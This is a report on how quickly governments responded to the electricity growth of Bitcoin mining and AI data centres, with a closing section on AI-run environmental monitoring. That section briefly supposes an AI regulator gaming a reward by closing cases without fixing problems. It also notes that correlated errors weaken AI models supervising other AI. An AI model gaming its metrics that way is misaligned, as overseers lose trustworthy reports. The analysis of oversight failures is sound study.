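Figures for earlier years are rougher. The International Energy Agency's *Data Centres and Data Transmission Networks* gives 4 TWh for all cryptocurrency mining in 2015. In *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use* (2019), a review of published estimates written for a cryptocurrency advocacy group, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey put Bitcoin at about 0.2% of the world's electricity in mid-2018, or roughly 46 TWh. These figures imply that electricity use doubled about every ten months. Bitcoin's price then collapsed, and growth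 slowed.

*Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) gives the index's revised figures as 89.0 TWh for 2021 and 95.5 TWh for 2022. The 2023 figure was 120 TWh, according to ThePricer, a consumer website relaying US government figures. The Cambridge researchers also survey mining companies. From the answers, they estimated that miners were using 138 TWh a year in June 2024, about 0.5% of world electricity use (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Cambridge study*, 2025). Preliminary results from their next survey put the rate at about 190 TWh a year in December 2025 (TheEnergyMag, *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*).

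| Period | Electricity use at start (TWh a year) | At end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to mid-2018 | 4 | 46 | 10 months |
| Mid-2018 to 2021 | 46 | 89 | 3.2 years |
| 2021 to 2023 | 89 | 120 | 4.6 years |
| June 2024 to December 2025 | 138 | 190 | 3.3 years |

The index's latest reading, apparently from 2026, is lower, at about 151 TWh, according to *Myth*, an undated page by 21shares, an investment company that sells cryptocurrency funds. Part of the drop is due to a difference in method, since the 190 TWh figure came from a survey. But Bitcoin's price also fell by about a third between January 2025 and March 2026, which would have made the least efficient machines unprofitable.

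### How outsiders estimate the figure

Anybody can work out the network's total computing power from the public record, because it shows how hard the puzzle is and how quickly miners solve it. The record doesn't show which machines they use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes a striking comparison: one purpose-built machine drawing 1,372 watts can make as many guesses as half a million PlayStation 3 consoles drawing 40 megawatts. The calculation is

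power = computing power × energy per guess × overhead

Suppose the network makes a billion trillion guesses a second, which is within the range for March 2026, and the overhead for cooling and other equipment is 10%. Mining then takes 193 TWh a year if the average machine uses 20 joules per trillion guesses, or 145 TWh if it uses 15.

The index's researchers assume that nobody runs a machine at a loss. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that each day they start with a list of more than 100 machines and remove any that would cost more to run than they earn, with electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour. They calculate the lower limit as if every miner used the most efficient machine left, and the upper limit as if every miner used the least efficient. The central estimate uses a mixture weighted towards newer machines.

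The index's lower and upper limits were 21 and 146 TWh at its launch and 40 and 445 TWh at one later point, according to The Electricity Forum's *How Bitcoin's vast energy use could burst its bubble*. In 2023 they were 67 and 240 TWh. The central estimate can also change long afterwards. In August 2023 the researchers cut the 2021 figure from 104 to 89 TWh after comparing their model with American import records and one manufacturer's sales, which showed that they had assumed too many old machines were in use.

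EPRI's estimates have bigger problems. It puts Bitcoin's electricity use at about 10 TWh in 2014 and 175 TWh in early 2025, a 17-fold rise, but also claims that the electricity needed for each block rose 163-fold. These can't both be right, because the number of blocks mined each year barely changes. EPRI's 2014 figures for computing power and efficiency imply little more than 1 TWh, so its 10 TWh estimate looks too high.

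These errors are modest, though, when measured in doublings. The 2023 range covers slightly less than two doublings, and a factor-of-two mistake in a central estimate would make a warning one doubling too early or too late. Outsiders could tell that mining was growing fast without knowing exactly how much electricity it used.

### How long governments took

As early as June 2014, the Irish researchers Karl O'Dwyer and David Malone estimated that mining might already use about as much electricity as Ireland, though later figures suggest this was much too high. In May 2018, the Dutch economist Alex de Vries published a widely reported warning, "Bitcoin's Growing Energy Problem", in the journal *Joule*. The table gives the time from each of these dates to each response.

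| Response | Date | Years after the 2014 estimate | Years after the 2018 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China orders a crackdown on mining | May 2021 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Kazakhstan cuts off miners' power | January 2022 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| New York's moratorium becomes law | November 2022 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| US government approves an emergency survey | January 2024 | 9.6 | 5.7 |

In 2019, China's economic planners listed Bitcoin mining among industries to eliminate, then dropped it from the final list. On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, the cabinet, called for a crackdown, citing financial risk. Provinces began ordering mines to close within days. The network's computing power reached its lowest point on 27 June, just over five weeks after the announcement. In September, national agencies confirmed the ban across the country.

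Many Chinese miners moved to Kazakhstan because coal power was cheap there. The country's share of the world's mining rose from 8.2% at the end of April 2021 to 18.1% in August, according to Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why*. By autumn the grid was short of power. The grid operator cut miners off in January 2022, and the government raised their taxes and began closing unregistered mines. A law requiring licences took effect in 2023. The government took only a few months to act, but people had already had blackouts by then.

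Mining companies started seeking cheap hydroelectric power in New York in 2017, and some towns paused new mines in 2018. The state's two-year moratorium came in November 2022, but it stopped new permits only for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied mines directly. Mines that bought electricity from the grid could still expand. Officials published a draft of their environmental review in May 2025, six months after the moratorium expired. It showed that the 11 mining companies they examined got 6.1 of their 7.7 TWh from the grid.

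By early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had identified 137 American mines but had no direct count of their electricity use. Its best estimate was between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's total. According to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the EIA's survey of mining companies, the agency wanted better data to help prevent power cuts and price spikes the following winter. The EIA already had authority to ask for the data, but the usual approval process takes several months, so it requested emergency clearance and received it on 26 January. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) reports that the EIA then ordered 82 mining companies to answer.

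The mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas trade association sued on 22 February, calling the urgency "contrived and self-inflicted". A judge paused the survey, and the government settled on 1 March (Baker McKenzie, 2024). The EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. It would have to invite public comment before trying again, according to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*. The emergency procedure was supposed to save months, but by April 2026 the EIA had not tried again to survey miners. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilot studies of data centres, and it plans a compulsory survey later.

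Other recent measures address local power shortages rather than total use. Russia banned mining in several regions from January 2025. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new electricity users in an emergency, though the state also pays miners to switch off when power is scarce. Two bills before Congress would make federal agencies collect electricity data from data centres, and one explicitly covers mines.

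Mining companies had requested about 20 gigawatts of new connections in Texas by December 2025. That is roughly what the whole Bitcoin network uses now, although companies often request connections they never build.

### What happened after China's ban

China's share of mining was already falling before the crackdown, from over 65% in April 2020 to 46% a year later, as ForkLog reported. It was still by far the largest of any country. After the crackdown, the network's computing power fell from close to 200 exahashes a second in spring to a one-day low of 57 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). That low exaggerates the drop, because a day's figure depends partly on how many blocks miners happened to find.

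Computing power was back to 194 exahashes by 21 December, less than six months after the low, and set a record of 248 in February 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that American computing power rose from 26 exahashes in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, when the United States had 38% of the world total. Kazakhstan had 13%, Canada 6% and Russia 5%.

China's reported share of the world's Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. Nobody could have built that many secret mines in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners had kept running and used foreign internet connections to hide their locations until they felt safe. The researchers get location data from companies that pool miners' computing power, and those companies see only internet addresses. Their map also gave Germany a 3% share,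 though they knew of no significant mines there.

Between August 2021 and January 2022, recorded computing power rose more from Chinese miners reappearing in the data than from American growth. Some of the apparent migration may therefore have been machines that never moved. China's ban clearly closed large, visible mines, but covert mines still had a fifth of the market seven months later. In late 2025, the industry data company Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14%, the third largest of any country.

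The ban had little effect on Bitcoin mining's worldwide electricity use, which was 7% higher in 2022 than in 2021, according to the index. The ban may have increased pollution. De Vries and colleagues estimated that each unit of electricity used for mining caused about 17% more carbon emissions by August 2021 than in 2020, partly because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower.

Critch's slower stories include the same sequence, in which a country imposes rules and companies move to countries with looser ones. In 2021, the year China expelled the Bitcoin mining industry, Texas lawmakers set up a group to plan support for it. A government with strong powers could close most of its own mines within weeks, but no authority could do so worldwide.

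### How far the comparison holds

Bitcoin mining's electricity use doubled about four and a half times between 2015 and 2021, when China banned mining. If Bitcoin had been an environmental threat detected in 2015 with 6.6 doublings left, the first large government to respond would have acted with about two remaining, and its ban wouldn't have reduced the industry's total electricity use. But mining used only about half a per cent of the world's electricity, so most governments had little reason to hurry. Bitcoin is therefore better evidence of how governments treat a growing industry that seems harmless than of how they would treat an emergency.

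Bitcoin mining was also unusually easy to detect and to move. Anybody can calculate the network's computing power each day from public data, whereas a private network of factories could keep its output secret. A mining computer weighs about as much as a small suitcase and works anywhere with electricity and an internet connection. Steelworks and metal ore mines can't move to another continent in six months, so if one country banned them, less production would move abroad at first. But an economy with spare machine-building capacity could still build replacements elsewhere.

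Bitcoin's growth is a poor guide to how long an industrial explosion could last, because it depends on the coin's price and the halvings of the mining reward. Miners compete for a reward that doesn't grow when they add machines, while a robot factory could keep producing more goods as it expanded. Bitcoin's electricity use doubled every 1.3 years on average over the six years to 2021. If it had kept that pace, it would have reached about 750 TWh a year in 2025, roughly four times the actual figure. In 2018 Camilo Mora and colleagues projected that Bitcoin could cause enough emissions to warm the planet by 2 °C within 30 years if it replaced other cashless payments. Critics pointed out that the projection included machines too inefficient to earn money.

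Changing a cryptocurrency's rules can also remove nearly all of its demand for electricity. In September 2022, the developers and users of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using guessing contests and began choosing who adds each block from among people who have put down a deposit. Ethereum's electricity use fell by over 99%, although some miners switched their machines to other currencies. No government ordered the change, and Bitcoin's users have shown no serious interest in copying it.

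Most importantly, mining computers can't build more mining computers. Three manufacturers, all founded in China, make over 85% of them, and these manufacturers depend on a few chip factories. When demand surged, miners had to wait for deliveries, and after China banned mining, some new machines sat in warehouses because miners had nowhere to plug them in. A fully automated economy could make its own machines and the buildings to house them.

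The small number of manufacturers also gave governments a way to slow mining worldwide by restricting sales of new machines. China closed its mines in 2021 but allowed the manufacturers to keep exporting.

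## Checking the estimates against AI data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run software for other people. They used about two and a half times as much electricity as Bitcoin miners in 2025, and AI companies are now building the largest ones to train and run their models. Officials have forecast the growth of data centres for years, and most national governments want it, so data centres resemble the early stages of an industrial explosion more closely than Bitcoin mining does.

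### How fast demand has doubled

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. That is 17% more than in 2024, which implies about 415 TWh that year. Total electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The 17% growth in data centre use is close to the 15% a year that Nachtrieb and Smith extrapolated to the point where the oceans would boil.

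The parts of the industry that serve AI have grown much faster. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the most advanced AI sites more than tripled their capacity in 18 months. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site in the world had the computing power of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024, and the largest in May 2026 had the power of 760,000.

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
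| Electricity use of all data centres, 2024 to 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity use of all data centres, projected for 2025 to 2030 | 485 to 950 TWh | 5.2 years |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, projected for 2025 to 2030 | Threefold | 3.2 years |
| Capacity of the most advanced AI sites, over 18 months | More than threefold | Under 1 year |
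| Computing power of the largest AI site since August 2024 | Epoch AI's fitted trend | 7 months |

The last two rows show growth at least as fast as the central case, but they describe a small part of the industry. Computing power also grows faster than electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus, the site that xAI opened in Memphis in September 2024, started with 100,000 H100s. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server, they would have drawn about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The power of the largest site has therefore doubled about every nine months. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by mid-2028 would need 2,263 megawatts, which implies that the next doubling will take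 about 16 months.

Someone who tracks only data centres' total electricity use could take years to see how fast AI sites' use is growing. Suppose AI sites used a fifth of the electricity, and their use grew by 50% a year while the rest grew by 9%. The total would rise by 17% in the first year, as it did in 2025, but after five years it would be rising by 32% a year. The IEA's projection assumes that growth in AI sites' use will slow to about 25% a year.

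Data centres now draw 55 gigawatts on average, about 0.3% of the energy people use. Their power use would have to double almost three more times to reach the 2% at which an automated sector would stand out in world energy statistics. They became obvious much sooner to the towns and regional grid operators that had to supply them.

### Colossus

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and SpaceX has since bought it. Its website says that it built Colossus in 122 days, partly because it brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for the grid, as Taft (2025) reported in the magazine WIRED. The chips had doubled to 200,000 by February 2025. A second site, Colossus 2, followed in the same city, with its power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi.

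Most of the dates below come from *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent xAI's opponents.

| Event | Colossus 1, Tennessee | Power plant for Colossus 2, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Local chamber of commerce announces the data centre | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| Turbines start to arrive | Summer 2024 | August 2025 |
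| xAI applies for an air permit | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Regulator grants the permit | July 2025, for 15 turbines | March 2026, for 41 turbines |
| Opponents go to law | Appeal in July 2025, dismissed in December | Lawsuit in April 2026, still undecided |

Memphis residents were the first to notice xAI's turbines. When the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the county health department for the site's permits in August 2024, the department had none. By the time xAI applied for a permit, it had been running as many as 35 turbines for six months, according to Wittenberg (2025), *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. SELC photographed all 35 from a plane in April 2025. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed that more than 30 were hot. A study of NASA data found only a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after the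 site opened, so photographs of the turbines were much clearer evidence than measurements of the air.

The Tri-State Defender reported that the health department defended the turbines by citing an exemption for equipment that stays in place for less than 364 days. In June 2025 the civil rights group NAACP gave notice that it would sue. xAI then removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The county's air pollution board dismissed the opponents' appeal as moot.

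By then the company had done much the same thing in Mississippi. NAACP (2026) alleges in its April complaint that xAI installed 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator had accepted them as "mobile" because each stayed on its trailer. In January 2026 the EPA stated that such turbines do need permits, and five days later xAI applied for one.

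Mississippi approved the permit application in eight weeks, less than half the time it took to build Colossus. The NAACP called the three weeks between the end of public comment and the decision absurdly short. But the argument over whether xAI needed a permit took years, and the company kept building while it went on.

The number of temporary turbines in Southaven reached 69, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. In August 2026 the company promised to replace the unpermitted ones with a larger permitted plant, which could take a year or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The US Justice Department had asked the court in June to end the NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines, partly on national security grounds. A federal judge refused on 19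 October, and on 30 October she ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources. She had not yet decided whether to order them shut down, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Mississippi's regulator replied that the ruling doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the case.

Water regulation was no more effective. Inspectors found in July 2026 that the company had begun clearing land for another data centre in Southaven, apparently around the start of the year, without the permit meant to keep building debris out of streams. SpaceX told investors that it might have to pay a penalty of up to $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the $20 billion that the data centre will cost.

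### Limits on connecting to the grid

Ireland restricted data centres before most other countries did because the centres strained its small grid early. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to its Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the energy regulator told EirGrid, which runs the grid, to favour applicants outside congested areas who could generate their own power or cut their use on request. EirGrid then stopped taking on new data centres around Dublin and expected this to last until 2028.

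Data centres that already had contracts could still fill their buildings with computers. Their electricity use rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to 7 TWh in 2024, when it made up 22% of the national total. Even with the limit in force, it was doubling every 3.7 years, faster than the electricity use of data centres worldwide in 2025. Some developers applied to the gas network instead, to run their own generators. In December 2025 the regulator let new data centres connect again if they provide generation or storage to match their demand. After six years, they must also meet 80% of that demand with new Irish renewable power.

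Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers moved to the nearest land outside its borders. Epoch AI's records include a large AI site in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, and another on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Many cryptocurrency miners similarly left China after it banned mining, though the data-centre developers had to put up new buildings.

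American federal policy has mostly pushed the other way. In October 2025 the energy secretary told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts, with quicker studies for those willing to cut their use when power is short. In December the commission ordered PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write terms for data centres built next to power stations. These measures deal with who pays and how fast a site connects, but don't limit how much electricity the industry can use.

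### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data centre waiting to connect. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) said that no project could move forward until the audit was complete. Abbott wrote that some data centres had ignored an earlier state survey of their water and power use. The order applied to projects in the queue, so data centres already connected kept running. ERCOT expected the audit to take several months, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

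A freeze on grid connections doesn't stop a developer who builds a private power station. On 21 September Abbott closed part of that gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for the same projects. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) describes a report by campaigners that, within days, the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired plants meant to supply data centres. Abbott's office denied that any permits had been approved. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported that the agency said it had suspended the permits, and that it shut down its automated filing system so that staff would review each application on paper. The order had failed at first because software was still processing applications under the old rules.

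Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. The permit freeze ended on 16 November, after eight weeks. The stated reason was that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, but ERCOT had not published any findings. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

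Other places have also tried moratoria. Maine's legislature passed a statewide one in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. New York has also adopted a moratorium, according to *Суд разрешил продолжить иск против xAI из-за 35 газовых турбин дата-центра Colossus* (2026), a report on the Southaven lawsuit by the Russian technology site iXBT. These measures all affect new projects and leave existing ones running.

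### What officials could see

Regulators had plenty of information about what companies planned. By late 2026, ERCOT's queue of large users asking to connect had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texan grid's record demand. About 90% of it was for data centres. But only about 3.4 gigawatts of data centres were operating in Texas, with another 4.7 under construction, according to estimates quoted in *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, an article by the energy advocacy group Life:Powered.

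The requests were therefore about 125 times the capacity in operation. That gap is seven doublings, about as long as the whole 6.6-doubling response window in the earlier example. An official who took the queue literally would think the emergency had already arrived, but learning to ignore it would leave the official with no warning. The chairman of the utility commission has said that much of the requested load will never come.

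Developers inflate the queue because applying costs little compared with waiting for a connection. They may apply in several places for one project, and the IEA says they often request larger connections than they need at first. The 2025 Texas law is meant to discourage this by requiring applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and prove that they control a site.

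Officials knew much less about what data centres actually used. ERCOT's audit had over 250 questions, and 95% of projects had answered by early December 2026. But when ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise and location, only six were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT offered to publish the county instead of the exact coordinates. It planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the results a week later.

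Since 2024, the European Union has required any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report its yearly energy and water use. The European Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Well under half of the data centres that should have reported did so in the first round. Separately, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use.

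People outside government have measured some sites better. Epoch AI uses satellite photographs, permits and company statements to estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment or number of chips. About 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, or half a doubling. Epoch AI can't determine how heavily the computers are used, and it tends to miss sites below 100 megawatts, but its error is far smaller than the gap between Texas's queue and what has been built there.

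### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Forecasters have been wrong about data centres in both directions. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. In 2007 the EPA, more cautiously, expected electricity use by American data centres to rise from 61 TWh in 2006 to over 100 TWh by 2011. They used only about 70 TWh in 2014, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, because companies had moved their software from underused servers in their own offices to large, efficient sites.

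The laboratory then expected electricity use to change little, reaching 73 TWh in 2020. But the easy savings were running out and companies began buying chips for AI. By 2023 American data centres used 176 TWh, more than double the figure for 2018. Forecasters had twice assumed that the current trend would continue, first just before growth levelled off and then just before it resumed. Someone who watched only electricity use would have had no warning of either change.

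Recent global forecasts have held up better so far. In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh by 2030, roughly three times the present estimate. In 2025, the IEA projected 945 TWh, and a year later it raised that by only 5 TWh, as currentclimatedp notes in *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA's estimate has been steady for only one year, though, and it now sees a chance of much higher use after 2030 if manufacturers relieve equipment shortages.

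### What slowed the growth

Electricity use grew by only 17% in a year when five technology companies spent over $400 billion, because equipment was in short supply. The IEA expects their spending to rise by another 75% in 2026, a rate that would double it in 15 months if it continued. But factories can't immediately expand to make everything that this money could buy. The IEA reports long waits for grid connections and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory chips that will last until at least the end of 2027. Customers ordered 70% more gas turbines in 2025 than in 2024, and some large models now take more than five years to arrive, according to an Oak Ridge report that The Vanguard USA cites.

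These delays are longer than most of the legal ones. The freeze on permits in Texas lasted eight weeks, and at Colossus the law barely interrupted construction. The law was effective where it controlled access to a scarce grid, as around Dublin, but developers who can supply their own power avoid that control. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers plan to run the largest campuses proposed in 2025 entirely off the grid. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030. It adds that a reliable private plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the computers use, and that about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

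People still design, build and own data centres, and there are too few electricians, turbine factories and chip plants to build them as fast as investors would like. These shortages, rather than any law, have given governments several years to respond. Governments would lose much of that time in a fully automated economy, because machines could build turbine factories too. A small version of this has already begun, with SpaceX making its own turbine blades to speed up the supply of generators for its data centres. In Binder's model, similar shortages hold back electricity supply for the first few years and then ease.

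Ireland's regulator acted about six years after data centres reached 5% of the country's electricity use. Over those six years, their use doubled about 1.7 times. An economy that doubled every year would have doubled six times in the same period, so a response that looked reasonably prompt in Ireland would have come far too late.

The Texas case is some evidence for a quicker response. Abbott had welcomed AI companies, but he froze their projects with a letter, using powers that he and his agencies already had. Voters had pressed him about electricity bills, smog, noise and water, complaints that do not depend on any finding about the global climate. Factories multiplying every year would cause the same local problems long before they overheated the planet, and might provoke the same anger. But companies can respond by building where few people live, and the federal government was arguing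 in court at the time that the turbines at Southaven were a matter of national security.

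## Judging monitoring and enforcement run by AI systems

Governments could try to keep up with an automated economy by automating their own work. Software could search satellite images for pollution, choose which factories to inspect, draft enforcement orders and, if the law allowed it, issue them. Agencies have already automated some of this work, mostly the early stages, so there is evidence of how much time it saves and how it goes wrong.

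### What agencies have already automated

UNEP's methane alert system is among the best-documented examples. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI model that checks new images of more than 3,800 sites every morning. The images come from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, public satellites that together photograph most places every two days. Analysts labelled almost 88,000 images by hand to train and test the model, spending up to five minutes on each.

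The test used 43,529 images from 2024, in which analysts had found 1,813 methane plumes. The model found 79% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images without one. An older method, which applies a fixed threshold to the methane signal, found the same share of plumes but wrongly flagged 69% of the images without one. The people who check the flags would therefore have far fewer false ones to review with the model.

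| Method | Images flagged | Flags that show a real plume | Plumes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, no AI | About 30,200 | 5% | 21% |
| AI model, normal setting | About 4,800 | 30% | 21% |
| AI model, strict setting | About 1,500 | 72% | 42% |

Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say the model lets five analysts do work that would otherwise take dozens. But at the normal setting about 70% of its flags are false alarms, so analysts check every one before UNEP contacts anybody. They must also identify each site's owner, because no up-to-date global list of owners exists.

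UNEP uses another set of models for data from spectrometers, which split light into hundreds of narrow bands and can detect smaller leaks. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several models cut false detections by over 74%. In 11 months the system processed about 25,000 scenes, from which analysts confirmed 2,851 leaks and sent 834 notices. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), UNEP's analysts can now process 12 to 15 times more data.

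For about a decade, software has also searched satellite images for deforestation. Fanny Moffette and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of letting people in tropical countries subscribe to free weekly alerts of forest loss. Deforestation became about 18% less likely in the African countries where people subscribed, but the alerts had no measurable effect on other continents.

Weather forecasting has changed fastest. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat Europe's leading physics-based model on 90% of the measures tested. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one in February 2025. Similar models can simulate over a thousand years of climate in a day.

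These models learn from past weather, which is a problem if the climate moves outside the range of that record. In a 2025 experiment, researchers removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data. The model then greatly underestimated the strength of new storms of that kind. Physics-based models are less prone to this error because they calculate how air and water behave. An agency that retired its physics-based models would lose the check on AI forecasts that it most needed in an unprecedented climate.

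AI can help inspectors choose where to go. Miyuki Hino and colleagues at Stanford (2018) trained software to predict which American facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. They calculated that visiting the facilities most likely to fail would uncover over seven times as many violations. This fell to about twice as many when they kept each state's inspection budget fixed and gave every facility some chance of a visit. Keeping inspections somewhat unpredictable gives up much of the gain, but otherwise a polluter who learned how the software worked could avoid inspection altogether.

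In permitting, AI has mostly automated paperwork. In British trials in 2025, a government tool called Extract turned old planning records into usable data in about three minutes each, compared with one to two hours by hand. Faster permitting also helps the industry grow. In Texas, permitting software kept processing applications after the governor's freeze.

### The case for delegation

Earlier sections treated response time as fixed while the economy sped up. If AI systems did part of the regulators' work, and improved along with the AI that ran the factories, that part could get shorter as the doubling time did. Suppose N doublings separate detection from catastrophe, the automated part of the response always takes n doublings, and the human part takes a fixed time h. People act in time if

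h < (N − n) × d

where d is the doubling time. With N at 6.6 and n at 2, three months of human deliberation are affordable as long as the economy takes at least 20 days to double. A year of deliberation is affordable down to a doubling time of about 2.6 months. Automating the rest of the work would therefore leave people time to think in the central case and some time even in the fast one.

Today's procedures are a long way from that. Even if AI eliminated the time it takes to prepare a proposed rule, an EPA rule might still take four years (about 60% of the 6.6-year window) instead of six. Much larger time savings would require shortening public comment, court review and the time companies get to comply.

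Besides being faster, automated monitoring can make cheating harder. Local officials in China once had some influence over the air pollution readings by which their superiors judged them. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that recorded levels of coarse particles rose by about 35% after the government installed automatic monitors that reported directly to Beijing. Recorded levels rose because the monitors had removed an opportunity to cheat, not because the air had suddenly got worse.

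Some automatic systems already act without human approval. If a power grid's frequency falls too far, relays disconnect whole neighbourhoods within a fraction of a second to prevent a wider blackout. Engineers can leave this to machines because they know exactly which quantity matters, have chosen the threshold beforehand, and can reconnect everyone within hours. A mistaken order to close factories could do much more harm.

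A regulator run by AI would also need the right goal. A methane detector finds only methane, and software that an agency rewards for closing cases quickly may close them without fixing anything. The regulator would need legal authority, since findings that nobody has to act on don't speed up the response, and independence from companies and politicians who would prefer different findings. Brazil's space research institute has tracked deforestation in the Amazon by satellite for decades. In 2019 the government dismissed the institute's director after the president disputed figures showing that deforestation was rising. The satellite data remained accurate, but enforcement weakened, and in 2021 yearly forest loss was the highest since 2006.

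### How automated oversight fails

People tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them to most of the events they were watching for. When the computer gave no alert for an event, those participants missed it 41% of the time, even though their other instruments showed it. Participants without the computer missed 3%.

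Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists judged mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

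UNEP's analysts may be fairly safe from trusting the model too much for now, because they reject most of what it flags and are constantly reminded that it makes mistakes. A more accurate model would give them fewer of those reminders. Analysts who look only at flagged images also never see the plumes that the model misses. UNRIC reports that AI had flagged 80–85% of the methane detections that experts later confirmed, which implies that the other 15–20% were found another way. If AI's share rose to 100%, it could mean either that the model now caught every plume or that analysts had stopped looking beyond the images it flagged.

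Skills can also fade when people rely on AI. A 2025 study at four Polish clinics looked at experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Within a few months, the share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%, though other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop.

An agency might hope to catch one AI system's mistakes with another. If two systems each miss a fifth of all problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If each misses a share p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

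p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 4% becomes 12%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured a related quantity across more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure and warned that it weakens the use of AI to supervise AI.

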